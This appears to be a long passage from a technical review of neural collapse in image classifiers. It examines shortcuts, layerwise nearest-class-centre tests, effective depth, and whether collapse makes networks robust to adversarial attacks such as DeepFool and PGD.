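One of their kernels describes a very wide network before training, and the neural tangent kernel describes the same network during training with very small steps. They proved that the tangent kernel's features are no more collapsed than those of the untrained network. In this approximation the features hardly move, so training can't gather them into tighter clusters. A third kernel adapts to the training data and gives tighter clusters. It matched small networks reasonably well on classes that a flat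 boundary can separate, but could fail on unbalanced or harder data in higher dimensions.

Yang and colleagues proved that subclasses can persist in a network with one hidden layer. Their inputs come from four well-separated Gaussian clouds, two for each label. After training, two inputs from the same cloud have much closer features than two inputs that share a label but come from different clouds. The theorem assumes the second layer is fixed and covers a limited number of training steps, so it doesn't rule out the subclasses eventually merging.

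Other results show partial collapse while letting the inputs influence the features. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) considers data in which inputs of the same class point in broadly similar directions and inputs of different classes do not. All features of a class end up pointing the same way, but their lengths can differ from image to image, so a feature vector can contain information beyond its label. Rescaling every vector to length 1, as some normalisation layers do, would remove this difference. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* proves that, in a three-layer network, a small training loss and a small gradient are enough for approximate NC1. Smaller values bring the features closer to collapse, but we can't infer from this result which cue the network used to achieve the small loss.

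### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studies how shortcuts affect collapse. Its main example is Corrupted CIFAR-10, where most training images of a class share one type of corruption and a few have a different type. A network can therefore label most of the training set by recognising the corruption.

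When 5% of the images were exceptions to the shortcut, a ResNet-20 learned the shortcut in about the first 60 of 500 passes through the data. NC1, NC2 and NC3 fell quickly during this period and then stalled. In the remaining passes, the network memorised the exceptions without learning to classify new images of the same kind. On the original CIFAR-10, which had no such shortcut, the measures kept falling towards zero.

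Wang and colleagues attribute the stall to a feature space that forms early around the shortcut and that a few exceptions can't undo. Whatever the exact mechanism, the measures become less useful as the shortcut becomes more reliable. For example, in an idealised network whose features encode only the corruption type and form a perfect simplex with ten corners, each exception lands on the corner of another class. The table gives the resulting scatter within classes relative to the scatter between them, next to the accuracies that Wang and colleagues measured on test images without the correlation.

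| Exceptions in training | Calculated scatter ratio, idealised network | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, ETF-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.12 | 39.5% | 65.3% |
| 2% | 0.046 | 27.2% | 54.6% |
| 1% | 0.023 | 21.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.5% | 0.011 | 17.1% | 40.1% |

As fewer training images contradict the shortcut, the calculated ratio moves closer to perfect collapse, while real accuracy falls towards 10%, the accuracy of guessing. If no images contradicted the shortcut, the ratio would be zero. Wang and colleagues also expect a network trained on such data to end in an exact simplex, although they did not train one. So the measures do not reveal the shortcut when every training image agrees with it, which is the most dangerous case.

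A stall isn't specific to shortcuts either, because difficult images, an optimiser such as AdamW or a small network can also keep features from collapsing. The random-label experiment suggests that a large enough network could memorise the exceptions and collapse anyway. ResNet-20 has about 0.27 million parameters, roughly a fortieth as many as a ResNet18, so its size may partly explain its stall.

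ETF-Debias, the method in the last column, uses the simplex to reduce shortcut learning. It attaches a fixed simplex vector to the features of each training image to indicate the type of corruption. The head can then get the shortcut from that vector, so the earlier layers are less likely to learn it. At test time, the method replaces the vector with zeros. The gains are large, but someone must know the shortcut in advance and record it for every training image.

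Errors in the labels cause a similar problem. *Evaluating the Fairness of Neural Collapse in Medical Image Classification* (2024) considers disease classifiers trained on data in which one group of patients is underdiagnosed. If some ill patients are labelled as healthy, a network that fits those labels will move these patients' features towards the healthy centre. Its collapse measures would improve as it learned the incorrect labels.

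*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* tested whether neural collapse makes networks rely on shortcuts, using four datasets. In one, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. In another, which contains pairs of sentences, negation words often accompany the label "contradiction". Earlier work had found that replacing only the head with one trained on held-out examples improved results for the groups with the lowest accuracy, such as waterbirds on land.

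The paper's initial hypothesis was that common groups dominate the class centres, so a head trained on collapsed features inherits that bias. Held-out features would not have collapsed, so a new head trained on them could do better. The experiments did not support this. Even the training features had hardly collapsed, and the new head did no better when the held-out set had the same mix of groups as the training set. It did much better when the groups were more balanced.

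These gains also show that the features held information about the bird as well as the background shortcut, because a new head can only use information already in the features. The old head had relied too heavily on the background.

According to the paper's literature review, Xu and colleagues (2025) observed that collapse makes representations less biased, and Lu and colleagues (2024) observed that it makes groups harder to separate. Both findings could follow from NC1, though they seem to conflict. If training images of waterbirds on land and on water all have the same feature vector, nobody can tell the background from it, even if the network used the background to recognise most of those images.

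## What do nearest-class-centre tests on earlier layers show?

In a collapsed network, the final features look much the same whatever cue the network used to tell the classes apart. Its earlier layers could be more informative, because the classes separate somewhere between the input and the final features. Several groups have therefore applied the nearest-class-centre (NCC) rule to every layer of a trained network.

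### The test, and how it differs from a linear probe

The procedure has three steps.

1. Run every training image through the trained network and record the activations of layer j as one long vector.
2. Compute the class centres from these vectors and apply the NCC rule in layer j.
3. Compare the answers with the correct labels, which gives the layer's NCC accuracy, and with the network's own output, which gives its NCC mismatch.

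Once a network labels every training image correctly, comparing the nearest-class-centre (NCC) rule with the network's labels gives the same result on those images as comparing it with the true labels. On test images, the two comparisons can differ widely. *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers* (Ben-Shaul and Dekel, 2022) reports a ResNet50 that labelled only 54.11% of the STL10 test images correctly. The NCC rule on its final features disagreed with the network on just 0.4% of the test images, so it reproduced nearly all of the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

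A linear probe is a less demanding test of a layer than the NCC test. The researcher freezes the network and trains a new linear classifier on the layer's activations, with no restriction on how it weights each direction. The NCC rule is also a linear classifier, because the boundary between two centres is flat, but the centres determine all of its weights. Training images that pass the NCC test at a layer are therefore always linearly separable there, but linearly separable images can still fail the test.

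Suppose a layer has two features. Class A contains the points (4, 1) and (−2, 1), and class B contains (−4, −1) and (2, −1). A probe that uses only the sign of the second feature labels all four correctly. The class centres are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the nearest-class-centre rule chooses A when the sum of the two features is positive, and it mislabels (−2, 1) and (2, −1). If the next layer only divides the first feature by four, the centres move to (0.25, 1) and (−0.25, −1), and the rule labels all four points correctly.

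The second layer raised NCC accuracy from 50% to 100% just by shrinking a direction that had been distorting the distances. It computed nothing new about the input. A rise in probe accuracy on new images would be better evidence that a layer has made the class more accessible. *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse* (Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2017 study by Alain and Bengio that found such a rise with depth.

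Linear probes can memorise their training labels. In the version of ResNet18 commonly used for CIFAR10, the first group of layers outputs 65,536 numbers per image. This is more than the number of training images (50,000), so a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, and only its accuracy on held-out images is very informative. The NCC rule is far less able to memorise because it fits only the class averages.

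### Agreement with the output, layer by layer

Ben-Shaul and Dekel trained ResNets on five image datasets for 350 passes through the data, largely following the 2020 set-up. A ResNet has four stages of layers. It averages the last stage's activations over all image positions (pooling) and passes the result to the head. The table gives the NCC mismatch on test images at the end of training, in per cent, next to the network's accuracy.

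| Dataset | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | After pooling | Network's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15.57 | 10.05 | 3.97 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 99.61 |
| FashionMNIST | 26.44 | 21.20 | 16.62 | 9.01 | 0.11 | 93.82 |
| CIFAR10 | 52.88 | 40.80 | 25.59 | 10.22 | 0.37 | 80.96 |
| STL10 | 59.84 | 56.96 | 51.36 | 15.32 | 0.40 | 54.11 |
| CIFAR100 | 76.62 | 69.76 | 58.56 | 37.82 | 5.23 | 53.31 |

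The mismatch falls at every step in every row. It also starts higher on the harder datasets, so Ben-Shaul and Dekel suggest using the first layer's mismatch as a rough measure of a dataset's difficulty for a given architecture.

Part of the apparent progress through a network depends on whether distance is a sensible measure at each layer. On CIFAR100, the pooling step cuts the mismatch from 37.82% to 5.23%, even though it has no learned weights and only averages over positions. Before pooling, two photographs of the same animal can be far apart because the animal stands on the left in one and on the right in the other. Averaging removes that difference, much as dividing by four did in the small example.

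Ben-Shaul and Dekel also conjectured that mismatch falls at every layer during the terminal phase. Their results mostly fit this, but mismatch rose slightly in six of 30 cases (five datasets with six measuring points each, including the class scores). The early stages hardly changed, and long training affected these networks mostly near the output. On CIFAR10, mismatch at the first stage went from 54.09% to 52.88%, while mismatch after pooling fell from 2.61% to 0.37%.

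They then added a penalty on the distance between activations and their class average, from a chosen layer onward. Final test accuracy rose from 54.11% to 56.65% on STL10 and from 53.31% to 54.29% on CIFAR100, with smaller gains on the easier datasets. The penalty may well help, but the researchers used the test images as their validation set, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

### A law of data separation

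NCC accuracy stops changing once it reaches 100%, so it can't show whether later layers keep tightening the clusters. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, used a continuous measure instead. Their "separation fuzziness" is D = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†), which is the 2020 measure of NC1 without the division by C, computed on the training images at each layer. They found that

D_l ≈ ρ^l · D_0

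where D_0 is the fuzziness of the raw images, D_l is the fuzziness after l layers, and ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. Each layer removes about the same fraction of the fuzziness that reaches it. In a 20-layer network, ρ was 0.818, so the fuzziness halved every 3.45 layers and ended at roughly 2% of its starting value.

The main experiments used fully connected networks with 100 units per layer, trained on 1,000 FashionMNIST images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. For three depths and three optimisers, the correlation between the layer number and log D was between −0.997 and −1.000, so log D fell almost linearly from layer to layer. But He and Su had tried five or seven learning rates in each case and kept the network that followed the law best. The pattern disappeared without batch normalisation and was less clear in ResNet18. In smaller residual networks, it appeared only when they counted a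 block of layers as one step.

He and Su argue that non-linear activations are crucial to the law because linear maps leave D roughly unchanged. An invertible linear map leaves D exactly unchanged when the class centres span the whole feature space, but they usually span only C−1 dimensions. In the small example above, dividing one feature by four, which is a linear map, reduces D from 2.25 to about 0.03. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) derives a similar geometric decay for purely linear networks, using scatter divided by the total spread of the centres. Linear layers can therefore account for some of the separation, though they can't separate classes that aren't already linearly separable.

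The paper draws practical conclusions that go further than its evidence. One is that a network following the law should do better on new images. The paper compares two networks with about the same training loss. The one that followed the law had a test accuracy of 23.85%, against 19.67% for the one that departed from it because of "frozen training". This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single pair of networks and both are wrong most of the time.

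Another argument is that equal progress makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its weights. Suppose two layers together reduce D to a quarter of its value, and each layer's ratio is off by a small error ε. If both ratios are 0.5, the product changes by about ε. If they are 0.25 and 1, it changes by about 1.25ε. The argument assumes the same error in every layer, which He and Su themselves call improbable. It also concerns changes to the weights, not the changes to the input image made in an adversarial attack.

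Because all layers contribute equally to an average over the training set, He and Su also conclude that no single layer can explain a prediction. But this is only an average, so for a particular photograph, one layer could still determine whether the network predicts a cat or a dog.

### Which layers collapse, and in what order?

Rangamani and colleagues tested all four properties of neural collapse at each layer, in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on four image datasets. They counted a layer as meeting NC1 if scatter within classes made up less than about 20% of the total variance, a much looser standard than the original limit of zero. In each network, all layers from some point on met this standard, and at those layers the NCC rule was about as accurate as the network itself. The centres came closest to a simplex in the last few layers. Parker, Onal and colleagues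 (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, also found some collapse in most hidden layers, usually more in deeper ones.

Rangamani and colleagues then tested whether the collapsed layers need training. They trained ten-layer networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST with the upper layers fixed as simplex matrices from the start. Fixing layers 7 to 10, which are normally collapsed, did not reduce accuracy, but also fixing any of layers 2 to 6 did. This is stronger evidence than a curve of NCC accuracy because it comes from changing the network. It shows that generic upper layers are good enough if the lower layers can adapt to them. Most of the learning specific to these images can therefore happen in the lower layers, which are the least collapsed.

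Hui and colleagues propose a "cascading collapse", in which the last hidden layer collapses and stops changing, which may then cause the layer before it to collapse, and so on backwards. They trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST images. The last layer collapsed first and most, the middle one later and less, and the first one least. They call this single run preliminary and leave open whether the earlier layers would eventually reach zero scatter.

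He and Su describe how much each layer contributes to reducing scatter, while Hui and colleagues plot how much is left after each layer. Both results can therefore be true of one network, even though He and Su seem to report the opposite order, with the lower layers in their networks learning to reduce fuzziness before the upper ones. For example, if three layers multiply the scatter by 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the amounts left are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.36. The least scatter is left after the last layer, although the first layer reduced it the most. Neither result shows that collapse in the last layer causes collapse in earlier ones.

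Theory only partly supports deep collapse as the natural end state. *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model* (2023) extends the unconstrained features model to several layers and proves that deep collapse is optimal for two classes. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli showed in 2024 that it is no longer optimal in the same model once there are enough layers and classes, because penalising the weights of many layers favours solutions of lower rank than deep collapse. Real networks may still collapse in several layers, but optimality doesn't explain why they do.

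A similar pattern appears outside image classification. In 2026, *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* reported that in networks that predict numbers, features below the last layer settle into a subspace with as many dimensions as the target. Results for transformers depend on the test. Ben-Shaul and Dekel fine-tuned the language model BERT on four two-class tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and found that the NCC rule agreed more with the output in deeper layers. He and Su found that their law does not hold for BERT. Both findings can be true because agreement can improve with depth without every layer making equal progress.

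### Effective depth

If the NCC rule already labels the training images correctly at layer 5 of a ten-layer network, the last five layers may seem unnecessary. Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022) turned this idea into a measure called ε-effective depth in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*. It is the lowest layer at which the NCC rule mislabels at most a share ε of the training images. If no layer meets this threshold, the ε-effective depth is the network's full depth.

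In one experiment on convolutional networks of different depths, trained on CIFAR10 with all hidden layers the same size, every network with at least eight hidden layers showed the same pattern. The nearest-class-centre (NCC) rule was right on nearly all training images from the eighth layer onwards. The layer where this begins, called the effective depth, barely changed as the networks got deeper. This is compatible with He and Su's law, in which every layer makes equal progress in separating the classes, because clusters can go on tightening long after each image is closest to the right centre. The extra layers may still do harm by discarding information that other tasks need (the "tunnel effect").

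Effective depth also changes when some training labels are wrong, while collapse at the last layer does not. Galanti and colleagues replaced some training labels with random ones. On CIFAR10, with ε = 0.02, the effective depth rose from 5 to 6 when 10% or 25% of the labels were random. On MNIST, with a much narrower ten-layer network and ε = 0.01, it rose from 5 to 10 when only 2% were random. In all the MNIST networks, the last hidden layer passed the NCC test perfectly.

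Part of this rise follows from the definition of effective depth. With ten classes, randomising 2% of the labels makes about 1.8% of all labels wrong. A middle layer that put every digit near the centre of its true class would count as wrong on about 1.8% of the training images, which is over the 1% limit. Effective depth then marks the layer by which the network has memorised the mislabelled images. This fits the paper's observation that corrupted labels tend to harm the NCC rule on middle layers less than they harm the full network.

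Galanti and colleagues use effective depth to estimate the error on new images. The reasoning runs as follows.

1. Split the labelled data into two equal halves, train a network on one and measure its effective depth.
2. Guess an error rate p, and give a randomly chosen share p of the other half wrong labels.
3. Find the smallest depth at which any network of this type could fit both halves under the NCC rule, wrong labels included.
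4. If the trained network mislabelled a share p of the second half, its own answers would form just such a set of partly wrong labels, and it would have fitted them at its effective depth. If that depth is smaller than the one in step 3, the network probably makes fewer mistakes than p.

The resulting bound on the average test error is roughly p plus the probability that the effective depth is not the smaller of the two. On MNIST the true error was 0.75%. A guess of p = 5% gave a useless bound of 105%, and a guess of 10% gave 10%. On FashionMNIST the best bound was 20% against a true error of 9.96%, and on CIFAR10 it was about 66% against 26.8% for the 16-layer network. These bounds are loose, but the older bounds in the paper's comparison all exceeded 300,000%.

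The bound relies heavily on the assumption that mistakes fall evenly over images and over wrong classes, but real classifiers confuse cats with dogs more often than with lorries. It also relies on the depth in step 3, which is a minimum over all possible weights, and nobody can search them all. Training some networks and taking the shallowest that succeeds can only overestimate this minimum, which makes the bound look better than it is.

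Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2023) warn in *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation* that separating classes too strongly can lead to overfitting, because features that generalise well keep the classes somewhat entangled. A low effective depth therefore isn't a goal in itself, either.

### Where the classes separate, and on what basis

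A curve of NCC accuracy shows the layer at which a simple rule can identify the class, but not which property of the image made that possible. In the example of cat photographs with a watermark, the small mark always looks the same, so it is easier to detect than the shape of a cat. A network that relies on the mark might well separate cats from dogs several layers earlier than one that relies on shape. Its effective depth would be lower, so its solution would appear simpler and better.

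Both halves of the data contain the watermark, so the bound on test error would correctly predict few mistakes on photographs of the same kind but would not reveal mistakes on cats without the mark.

Layerwise tests are more useful when combined with changes to the input. For example, one could erase the watermark from a set of cat photographs and run the NCC rule on every layer for both versions. If the two versions get the same answer up to layer 3 and different answers from layer 4 onwards, the watermark starts to affect which class centre is nearest at layer 4. This comparison shows something about what the network has learned, but only because the experimenter already suspected the watermark.

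## Does neural collapse make a classifier harder to fool?

Papyan and colleagues claimed in 2020 that neural collapse brings "stability against random noise and against adversarial noise". Adversarial noise is a change to an image, computed so that the network gives a different answer. They supported the claim with an argument about the classifier head and one set of measurements.

### Equal singular values

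If a feature vector h changes by Δ, the scores change by WΔ. The size of WΔ depends on the singular values of W, the factors by which W stretches a set of perpendicular directions. When these factors are very unequal, a small change in the most stretched direction can change the scores a lot. Under full collapse, W is a scaled simplex whose C−1 nonzero singular values are all equal, so the scores are equally sensitive to changes in every direction in the space of the centres.

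Suppose a ten-class head has nine nonzero singular values whose squares add up to 9. If they are all equal, each is 1, and a feature change of length 0.1 moves the scores by at most 0.1. If one is 2 and the other eight are about 0.79, a change of the same length can move the scores by 0.2. For a given sum of squares, the largest possible change in the scores is smallest when the nine singular values are equal.

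The mathematics is right, but it covers only the last layer, and Papyan and colleagues describe the stability as "in the last-layer". An attacker changes pixels, and every earlier layer acts on that change before it reaches the last one. Parseval networks, a 2017 method that they cite in support, keep the linear and convolutional layers throughout the network close to tight frames, whereas neural collapse does this only for the last layer.

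### What the 2020 measurements show

To measure robustness, Papyan and colleagues used DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change to an image that alters a network's prediction. DeepFool approximates the class scores near the image by linear functions, which makes the boundaries between classes flat. It moves the image to the nearest boundary and repeats both steps until the predicted class changes. They ran it on 100 test images for each of their 21 pairs of dataset and network, and divided the length of each change by the length of the image.

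Between the first pass with zero training error and the last pass, the average relative length of the changes DeepFool needed rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452 across the 21 pairs. Most of the improvement over the whole of training came in this terminal phase.

The mean is almost ten times the median, so a few pairs must account for most of the total gain. Eleven of the 21 pairs gained at most 0.0252 each. For the mean to reach 0.2452, the other ten must have gained at least 0.49 on average, or about half the length of the image. Changes that large are not subtle, so the mean is weak evidence about the small perturbations that make adversarial attacks worrying.

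The median is easier to interpret. A common limit for attacks on CIFAR10 allows every pixel value to change by 8/255 of its full range. After the usual preprocessing, a perturbation that changes every value by this much has a relative length of about 0.13. The median gain is about a fifth of that, an improvement that still leaves the classifier far from immune to attack.

The samples were also small. If the standard deviation of the required perturbation across images equals its mean, the average over 100 images has a standard error of about 10%. DeepFool does not always find the smallest perturbation, so the measured value is only an upper bound on the network's robustness. Some of the apparent gain could therefore come from DeepFool searching less effectively late in training.

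Even if the robustness gain is real, longer training could have caused it independently of collapse, just as it could have caused the accuracy gains. For example, weight decay continued to act on the earlier layers, which could have made the features less sensitive to changes in the pixels.

### From a margin between centres to a margin in pixels

Collapse puts the feature vector of every training image in the middle of a large region of feature space belonging to its class, which is the intuitive reason to expect robustness. Whether this protects the image depends on how far a small change in its pixels can move the feature vector.

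We can express this with a stretch factor L, usually called a Lipschitz constant, for which

‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

for every image x and every perturbation δ. If the feature vector of x sits exactly on its class centre, the NCC rule gives the same answer as long as L‖δ‖ is less than half the distance to the nearest other centre.

For ten classes and centres of length 1, the calculation runs as follows.

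1. Two centres of a simplex are √(20/9) ≈ 1.49 apart, so the boundary is about 0.745 from each.
2. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values. Changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74.
3. The guarantee therefore needs L to be below 0.745/1.74, or about 0.43.

If the feature vector starts 0.2 away from its centre, the remaining margin is 0.545 and L must be below about 0.31. Tighter clusters help a little, but perfect collapse only raises this limit to 0.43. Enlarging all the features doesn't help, because it increases L by the same factor as the margin.

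NC1 to NC4 don't limit L, because they describe only where the training images end up in feature space, and L also depends on where nearby images end up. The unconstrained features model can't be used to limit L either, because it has no inputs to perturb.

The same condition can be written in terms of scores. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) distinguishes the class margin, which is the gap between the top two scores, from the input margin, which is the smallest change to the input that alters the decision. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) links the two by stating that no adversarial example is closer than the classification margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. For a simplex head with weights of length 1, the class margin at a centre is 1.11. The head multiplies feature changes by at most 1.054, and the difference between two scores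 can change up to √2 times as fast as the whole score vector. The input margin is therefore at least 1.11/(√2 × 1.054 × L), which is again 0.745/L. Equal singular values enter the calculation, but the size of the input change they protect against still depends on L.

Separating the classes also requires some stretching. If two images from different classes are a distance D apart and land on centres 1.49 apart, L must be at least 1.49/D. This method can therefore guarantee a radius of at most D/2 for the closest such pair. A factor of 0.43 is possible only if every pair of training images from different classes is at least 3.48 apart, twice the length of the perturbation.

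*Mathematical theory of deep learning* shows that, under suitable assumptions about the training set, there is a network that labels it correctly and has no adversarial examples within a certain radius of the training images. Ordinary training won't necessarily find that network. The book also notes the criticism that strictly limiting a network's Lipschitz constant may restrict what the network can compute.

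A guarantee of this kind is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. L is the most the network stretches distances anywhere, so a network with a larger L could still be robust around most images. But without further evidence, we can't infer robustness to pixel changes from a wide gap between class centres.

### The same collapse with any degree of robustness

Alqithami (2026) made the point exact in *CÆNL* with an example small enough to check by hand. The inputs are points (u, v) in a square with sides of length 1. Class 1 contains (0.25, 0.4) and (0.25, 0.6), and class 2 contains (0.75, 0.4) and (0.75, 0.6). The first feature decreases linearly with u, from 0.98 at class 1 to −0.98 at class 2, and the head chooses class 1 when this feature is positive. The second feature depends only on v and has no effect on the decision.

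Alqithami then adds a narrow spike to the first feature just to the right of each class. Each spike is zero at the training points, so their features, scores and loss stay exactly the same. The spike reaches its full height a distance η away, where it reverses the sign of the feature. The table shows how the nearest boundary changes.

| Spike | First feature of class 1 | Largest stretch factor | Distance from class 1 to the boundary |
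|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.98 | 3.9 | 0.25 |
| η = 0.1 | 0.98 | 23.5 | 0.042 |
| η = 0.01 | 0.98 | 200 | 0.0049 |
| η = 0.001 | 0.98 | 1,960 | 0.0005 |

The last number in each row is the feature margin divided by the stretch factor. Moving all four points to the right by η makes the network misclassify all of them, and η can be as small as we like.

The original example keeps some scatter within each class. If we set the second feature to zero, that scatter disappears and all four properties of collapse hold exactly, but the boundary stays just as close. Perfect collapse on the training set is therefore compatible with any degree of fragility. As Alqithami stresses, the example doesn't show that real networks contain such spikes; we have to attack those networks to find out.

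### Attacking collapsed networks

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this systematically in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. They trained a VGG and a ResNet18 on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with three runs each, for 400 passes through the data, long enough to reach the terminal phase.

They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, or PGD. The main version for CIFAR works like this:

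1. Compute how the loss changes with each pixel value.
2. Change every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Undo any part of the change that goes beyond 8/255 from the original value.
4. Repeat until there have been ten steps.

As a control, they added random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to each pixel value. On a CIFAR image, this noise typically has a length of about 1.74, which is also the maximum length of the attack's perturbation.

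The random noise hardly affected the collapse measures of the ordinarily trained networks, but the attack reduced their accuracy to zero and the collapse disappeared. When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked training images by their true class, the features were no longer tightly clustered and the class averages no longer formed a simplex.

The contrast fits the stretch calculation. Random noise spreads across all 3,072 dimensions, so on average only about 1/55 of its length falls along any one direction. An attack can put much more of its length into the few directions that the network stretches most. Robustness to random noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attacker. An account of collapse that mentions only "noise" would leave out this difference.

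Su and colleagues grouped the attacked features by predicted class and found that the average of each group pointed in nearly the same direction as that class's original centre. The attack had moved the feature vectors from one cluster to the neighbourhood of another, which the paper calls "cluster leaping". The attack was designed only to increase the loss for the correct label, so the features could have ended up just beyond a decision boundary or far from every centre.

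An untargeted attack can send many images to one class and few to another, which makes the geometry harder to measure. Su and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a targeted attack, which moved images from class 1 to class 2, from class 2 to class 3 and so on, with the last class moving to class 1. The attack succeeded on every image. The averages of the attacked features again had nearly the angles of a simplex, and they lined up with the centres of the target classes. But the averages varied in length, and the individual features were more scattered than those of clean images.

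If the class centres have length 1, a feature must move a distance of 1.49 to get from one centre to another. A perturbation of length 1.74 or less can move it that far only if the feature moves at least 0.86 times the perturbation's length, which is twice the limit of 0.43. The attacked features varied in length, so this is only a rough figure for the real networks.

These results mean that collapse on clean training images is not sufficient for robustness. One successful attack is enough to show that a network is fragile, so this conclusion doesn't depend on using the strongest possible attack. Cluster leaping also weakens the interpretability claim. For an attacked photograph of a cat, "nearest to the dog centre" can correctly describe the head's decision without giving the user any hint that something has gone wrong.

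### Networks trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training replaces the clean images in each training step with attacked versions that keep their correct labels. Su and colleagues trained networks this way until they correctly labelled all the training images, both clean and attacked. The features of the clean images formed one simplex and those of the attacked images formed another, and by the end the two simplices coincided. The features of the attacked images remained more scattered than those of the clean ones.

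The two simplices moved apart during training before they came together. Su and colleagues explain that the clean clusters had barely formed early on, so an attack had little structure to disrupt. As clean accuracy rose, the attacks became more effective and the gap grew. It then shrank as the network learned to resist them. The larger the perturbations used in training, the better the geometry withstood an attack of 8/255.

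Collapse is sufficient for robustness if it also holds for perturbed images. If every allowed perturbation leaves an image's features close to the right class centre, the decision can't change. This is true almost by definition, because the stronger kind of collapse already requires the network to map attacked images correctly. Papyan and colleagues measured a different property in 2020, the collapse of clean images.

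Collapse on attacked training images also doesn't carry over to attacked test images. Su and colleagues report that the robust networks correctly labelled less than 40% of attacked test images, and the features of those images didn't form a simplex. Late in adversarial training, robust test accuracy rose slightly while the test features moved further from a simplex by the NC2 measure. The networks had partly memorised how to resist attacks on particular images.

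A second method, TRADES, gives a different picture. It minimises

CE(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x), f(x̄))

where f(x) is the network's prediction for the clean image, x̄ is an attacked version of it, CE is the usual cross-entropy and KL measures how much the two predictions differ. Su and colleagues used β = 6. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second rewards predictions that an attack doesn't change.

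Both terms approached zero, but the TRADES networks did not collapse in the same way. Their collapse measures were about ten times as large as those of adversarially trained networks, on both clean and attacked images, and their class centres did not approach a simplex even well into the terminal phase. The table compares the three kinds of training.

| Training | Clean training images | Attacked training images | What follows |
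|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | collapsed | not collapsed, accuracy zero | Clean collapse is not sufficient for robustness |
| Adversarial | collapsed | collapsed onto the same simplex, fitted correctly | Robust training can produce collapse |
| TRADES | far less collapsed | far less collapsed, but fitted | Strong collapse is not necessary for robustness |

The tenfold difference in the last row is only one of degree, and there is no agreed threshold at which collapse begins, so TRADES networks might still need some clustering. But they clearly don't need the nearly exact simplex that adversarial training produced.

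Ten steps of PGD is arguably a fairly weak test. This matters more for claims of robustness than for claims of fragility, because a stronger attack might succeed where PGD fails. The accuracies measured for the robust networks are therefore upper limits. The comparison of training geometries still holds, but the exact degree of protection remains uncertain.

### Can the scores reveal fragile inputs?

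In a robust network, the scatter that remains after training may even be useful. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) tests whether the score margin can stand in for the input margin, which takes a lot of computation, by measuring how closely the two agree in ranking test images. If they agree closely, a small perturbation could probably push an image with a small score margin across a boundary.

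This method works only because images in the same class have different features. According to the paper, the distance of a feature vector from its class centre contains the information about how close the image is to a boundary in pixel space. Suppose one photograph of a cat is 0.5 from the nearest boundary in pixel space and another is 3 away. If both collapse exactly onto the cat centre, they get the same scores, so nobody can use the scores to tell which is easier to fool. Exact collapse would therefore remove the signal the method uses, but the paper leaves open how the method would change as networks approach collapse.

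### Why early layers look robust

Su and colleagues also applied the NCC rule to the earlier layers of the attacked networks, using class centres from clean training images. In the early layers of an ordinarily trained network, the rule labelled about 40% of the attacked CIFAR10 images correctly on both the training and test sets, while the whole network labelled none correctly. Attacked and clean images also had similar collapse measures in the early layers, but these measures diverged in the later layers.

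A simple explanation is that the perturbation has not yet grown much in the early layers. If each of 18 layers made it 1.2 times larger, it would be 1.7 times its original size after three layers and 27 times after all 18. The early features would barely have moved, so their nearest centre would rarely change.

The 40% figure should also be compared with how well these layers classify clean images. In the ResNet that Ben-Shaul and Dekel trained on CIFAR10, the NCC rule at the first stage disagreed with the network's output on more than half of the clean test images. An early-layer rule this weak may lose little accuracy under attack because it doesn't classify many images correctly to begin with.

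More importantly, the attacker was trying to fool the whole network, not the early-layer rule. If a defender switched to that rule, an attacker could compute the gradient through the early layers and move images towards the wrong centres there. The experiment therefore shows where the attack takes effect, but not that early layers make a robust classifier. Su and colleagues found lower early-layer accuracy in adversarially trained networks, but they warn that the two figures aren't directly comparable because each network faced attacks computed against itself.

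### Collapse as a defence

Despite these results, researchers have continued to build defences around class geometry. *3D-ANC* (2025) applies the simplex to recognising 3D point clouds, which represent an object by a set of points on its surface. The theory of collapse offers a reason to expect well-separated classes from such a method, but it doesn't limit how far the features can shift when a few of the points move.

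*CCAR* (2026) argues for replacing the simplex with a block-diagonal geometry, in which different classes use different groups of feature coordinates. According to the paper, an ordinary simplex spreads information across all dimensions, whereas the blocks leave regions with almost no activity that can absorb a perturbation. This geometry is closer to neural collapse than it sounds, because class centres of equal length in separate blocks are perpendicular and so still form a simplex once we subtract their mean. The method mainly changes which coordinates the classes use. That could make the classifier harder to fool if it also makes the features less sensitive to pixel changes, but the arrangement of the centres doesn't ensure this.

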